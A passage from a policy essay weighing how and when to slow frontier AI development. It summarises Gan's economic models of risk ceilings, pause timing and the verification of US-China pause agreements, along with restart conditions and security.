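Pacing would also give someone the power to decide who may build AI. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei has written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also fears that expensive rules would protect the large companies that helped to write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the head of the company that is winning to set the pace. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.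 OpenAI similarly argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should set the pace, rather than any one company.

It matters who writes the rules for slowing AI development and how much discretion those rules allow. A government could use a cap on risk to punish a company it disliked, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Fixed shares of compute would apply equally to every company and leave less room for abuse, but they would slow development more crudely.

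*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that safety doesn't require slower progress. It proposes that governments avoid heavy rules for now and build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This would help governments respond faster rather than lengthen the window, and it would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. But a government that waits for a clear need may have only weeks left to act, and it would then have to slow AI down after all.

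### How much safety does a delay buy?

Slowing AI development reduces risk only if people learn enough during the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. Gan's model covers the same 18 months as the AI Futures Project's example and uses the same 75% chance of catastrophe.

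In the model, safety knowledge reduces the danger from every later AI system. If *h* is the hazard rate without that knowledge and *S* is the amount of knowledge, the hazard rate is *h* · e^(−*S*). The most advanced system has a hazard rate of 2.82 a month without safety knowledge, which means that it would cause a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the three leading companies together. To get below it, they need

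2.82 · e^(−*S*) ≤ 0.0492, so *S* ≥ ln(57) ≈ 4.05

Safety knowledge must therefore make the system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. If companies put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the delay adds 12.

The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the companies would need more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. Productivity would have to be at least 57% of the assumed figure (17.2 divided by 30). The true minimum is higher, because the 57% figure assumes that companies spend all their compute on safety, which would leave none for developing the final system.

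Gan therefore works out a practical plan in which companies do only safety research for a year. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so they end the year with four times as much. They can then repeat the original 18 months of development at the original speed with an eighth of their compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario.

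For the first two and a half years, customers would get no AI services from these companies, though over five years they would lose only 13% of the value. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a different plan would reduce customers' loss to about 4% and also leave a risk of 8%.

Much of the gap between 8% and 75% follows from the model's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence for pacing than it looks. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgement that its cap on risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and assumed that the cap would work like a one-year pause at the start. The model is therefore built on the opinion that delay makes people much safer, and someone who doubts that opinion has no reason to accept the 8%. The calculation is more useful for showing that a regulator would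 need to know how much protection a month of research provides.

If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing AI development would do harm. Limiting the share of compute used for capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. Making companies use older models for AI research would raise it by about 17 percentage points.

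A ceiling on monthly risk also does not guarantee a low total risk. If the risk stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Under Gan's plan, the chance is 8% only because the monthly risk stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

The government in Gan's model has to choose a rule before it knows how well safety research works. A 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo instead considers uncertainty about how people will learn of a technology's dangers. They find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This supports rules that officials can revise as evidence comes in, provided they can do so quickly enough.

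### Should a pause come early or late?

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when AI is most dangerous and can also do more of the safety research. Bostrom favours a late pause for a similar reason. In Gan's main scenario, however, an immediate pause works best. It reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if companies spend the year on safety research, because what they learn lowers the risk throughout the dangerous period. By month 17 of the 18, pausing increases the risk, because the system is already very dangerous during the pause and little development remains that could benefit from the research.

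The disagreement depends on whether lessons from weaker AI still apply to stronger AI. If half of those lessons become useless as AI gets stronger, and safety research becomes three times as productive with better models, Gan finds that the best time to pause is a little after month nine. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only slightly more than pausing immediately, 48 percentage points compared with 45.

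It would also be easy to miss the right moment. In this scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a government that planned to pause late but acted three months behind schedule would already have run most of the risk. That is a reason to pause somewhat too early, as is the chance that politicians will change their minds while they wait.

The AI Futures Project is sure that strong pacing should start by the time AI can do all of a company's coding, but its members disagree about whether to start it now. They agree on trying moderate pacing immediately, so that officials and companies learn how to run it.

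### An agreement with a deadline

A pause that both leading countries observe could last longer than a year, but each would worry that the other was secretly continuing development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan argues that this worry grows over time even if both countries keep their promise. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later has more chips and needs less time to catch up.

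In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If both pause but the follower cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less and less left to copy. The leader therefore has up to 12 months to discover the cheating and restart. If the follower begins to cheat a year into the pause, it needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and after two years it needs 5.74. Someone who compared only the two countries' best models would not see that this time had shrunk.

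Gan then asks when each country would choose to comply. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 units to a country, cheating without being caught is worth 3.2, and being caught leads to an open race worth 1. If *q* is the chance that the other side discovers the cheating in time, complying is at least as good when

2.5 ≥ 1 · *q* + 3.2 · (1 − *q*)

This requires *q* to be at least about 32%. But inspections cost money, and neither country will pay more for them than the 1.5 units it gains by avoiding a race. At the assumed price, the best system they can afford would take 18 months, on average, to discover a secret programme. It would need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of discovering one. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on no affordable amount of inspection removes the temptation to cheat.

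The table shows how this date changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never holds |
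| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never holds |

Cheaper inspections help most, because with them the pause agreement can hold until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, a cheater could no longer catch up before the pause was due to end. Shared safety research also helps because it makes complying safer, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, so on these figures it would need much better inspections or some limit on the growth of compute. If neither country could add chips, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking. Countries would then have to inspect chip factories as well as data centres, and worry about hidden ones.

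The dates deserve little confidence. Gan says no evidence guides some of the values the two countries place on each outcome. The example also assumes lower risks than the rest of the model, in which an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart and race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. In that case, the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly.

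Gan is the only author of both papers, which appeared in November 2026. Their numbers come from assumptions and a think tank's judgements, so other economists would need to test the models before anyone relied on a particular month. The argument that a pause becomes harder to police as compute grows depends on fewer assumptions and is probably the more lasting result.

In the same model, slowing down alone can increase the risk. If the follower keeps racing, the AI Futures Project's preferred cap on risk would raise the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the leader would slow down most at the end and the follower would catch up while both had very dangerous systems. A fixed share of compute for research, combined with more safety work, would lower the chance to 41%. A mutual two-year pause would lower it to 7% if the first country to finish can also end the danger from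 the other, but only to 79% if it cannot.

### Making use of the time

In 2023, Amodei objected to a pause on the grounds that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He now has a list, which includes running AI companies more carefully, training models to share human values, finding out what happens inside them, and testing them for longer. He and Lifland disagree about whether this would be enough. A government could ask companies to say in advance which dangers a delay should reduce and by how much, and then check the results. Without such a plan, a year's delay might only postpone the same risks.

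Verification has to be arranged early, because inspectors need access and equipment before anyone can rely on a pause. Six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, with much the same privileges as Anthropic's employees. Researchers with such access could check how an American company uses its compute, with help from whistleblowers and heavy penalties. Two rival states would want stronger checks, since either could hide a data centre or tamper with the equipment. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and changes to data centres that would let them run finished models but not train new ones. If the two countries have not prepared, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips until inspectors are ready, which would make an emergency pause extremely expensive.

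IFP recommends using the new US-China talks to prepare such measures and to write shared guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Neither country would have to agree to slow down first, so this work could begin even while both presidents oppose a pause.

Whether a country that slows down keeps its lead depends on security. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined state's spies, so racing ahead might let China steal a powerful model soon after the United States builds it. If companies improved their security during a slowdown, the American lead could even grow. Anthropic is using its own six-week delay partly to improve security and has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Many of them may be minor, so the total is a poor measure of the danger, but six weeks is a short time to fix them.

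**Conditions for restarting** are hard to agree on once a pause has begun, when companies are losing money and rivals may be catching up. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it will judge that progress itself. A condition would be more convincing if the company published it beforehand and outsiders decided whether it had been met. An agreement between countries would also have to specify what happens if the condition is never met, since both sides need to know whether they are agreeing to pause for five years or permanently.

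Governments would also have to control the speed of the restart. After a long pause, companies would have far more chips than before, and if they put all of them into capability research at once, AI could advance faster than if nobody had paused. Gan's plan avoids this by limiting capability research to an eighth of the available compute at the restart. Inspectors would have to stay after the pause ended to enforce this limit, when companies and governments would be impatient to move on.
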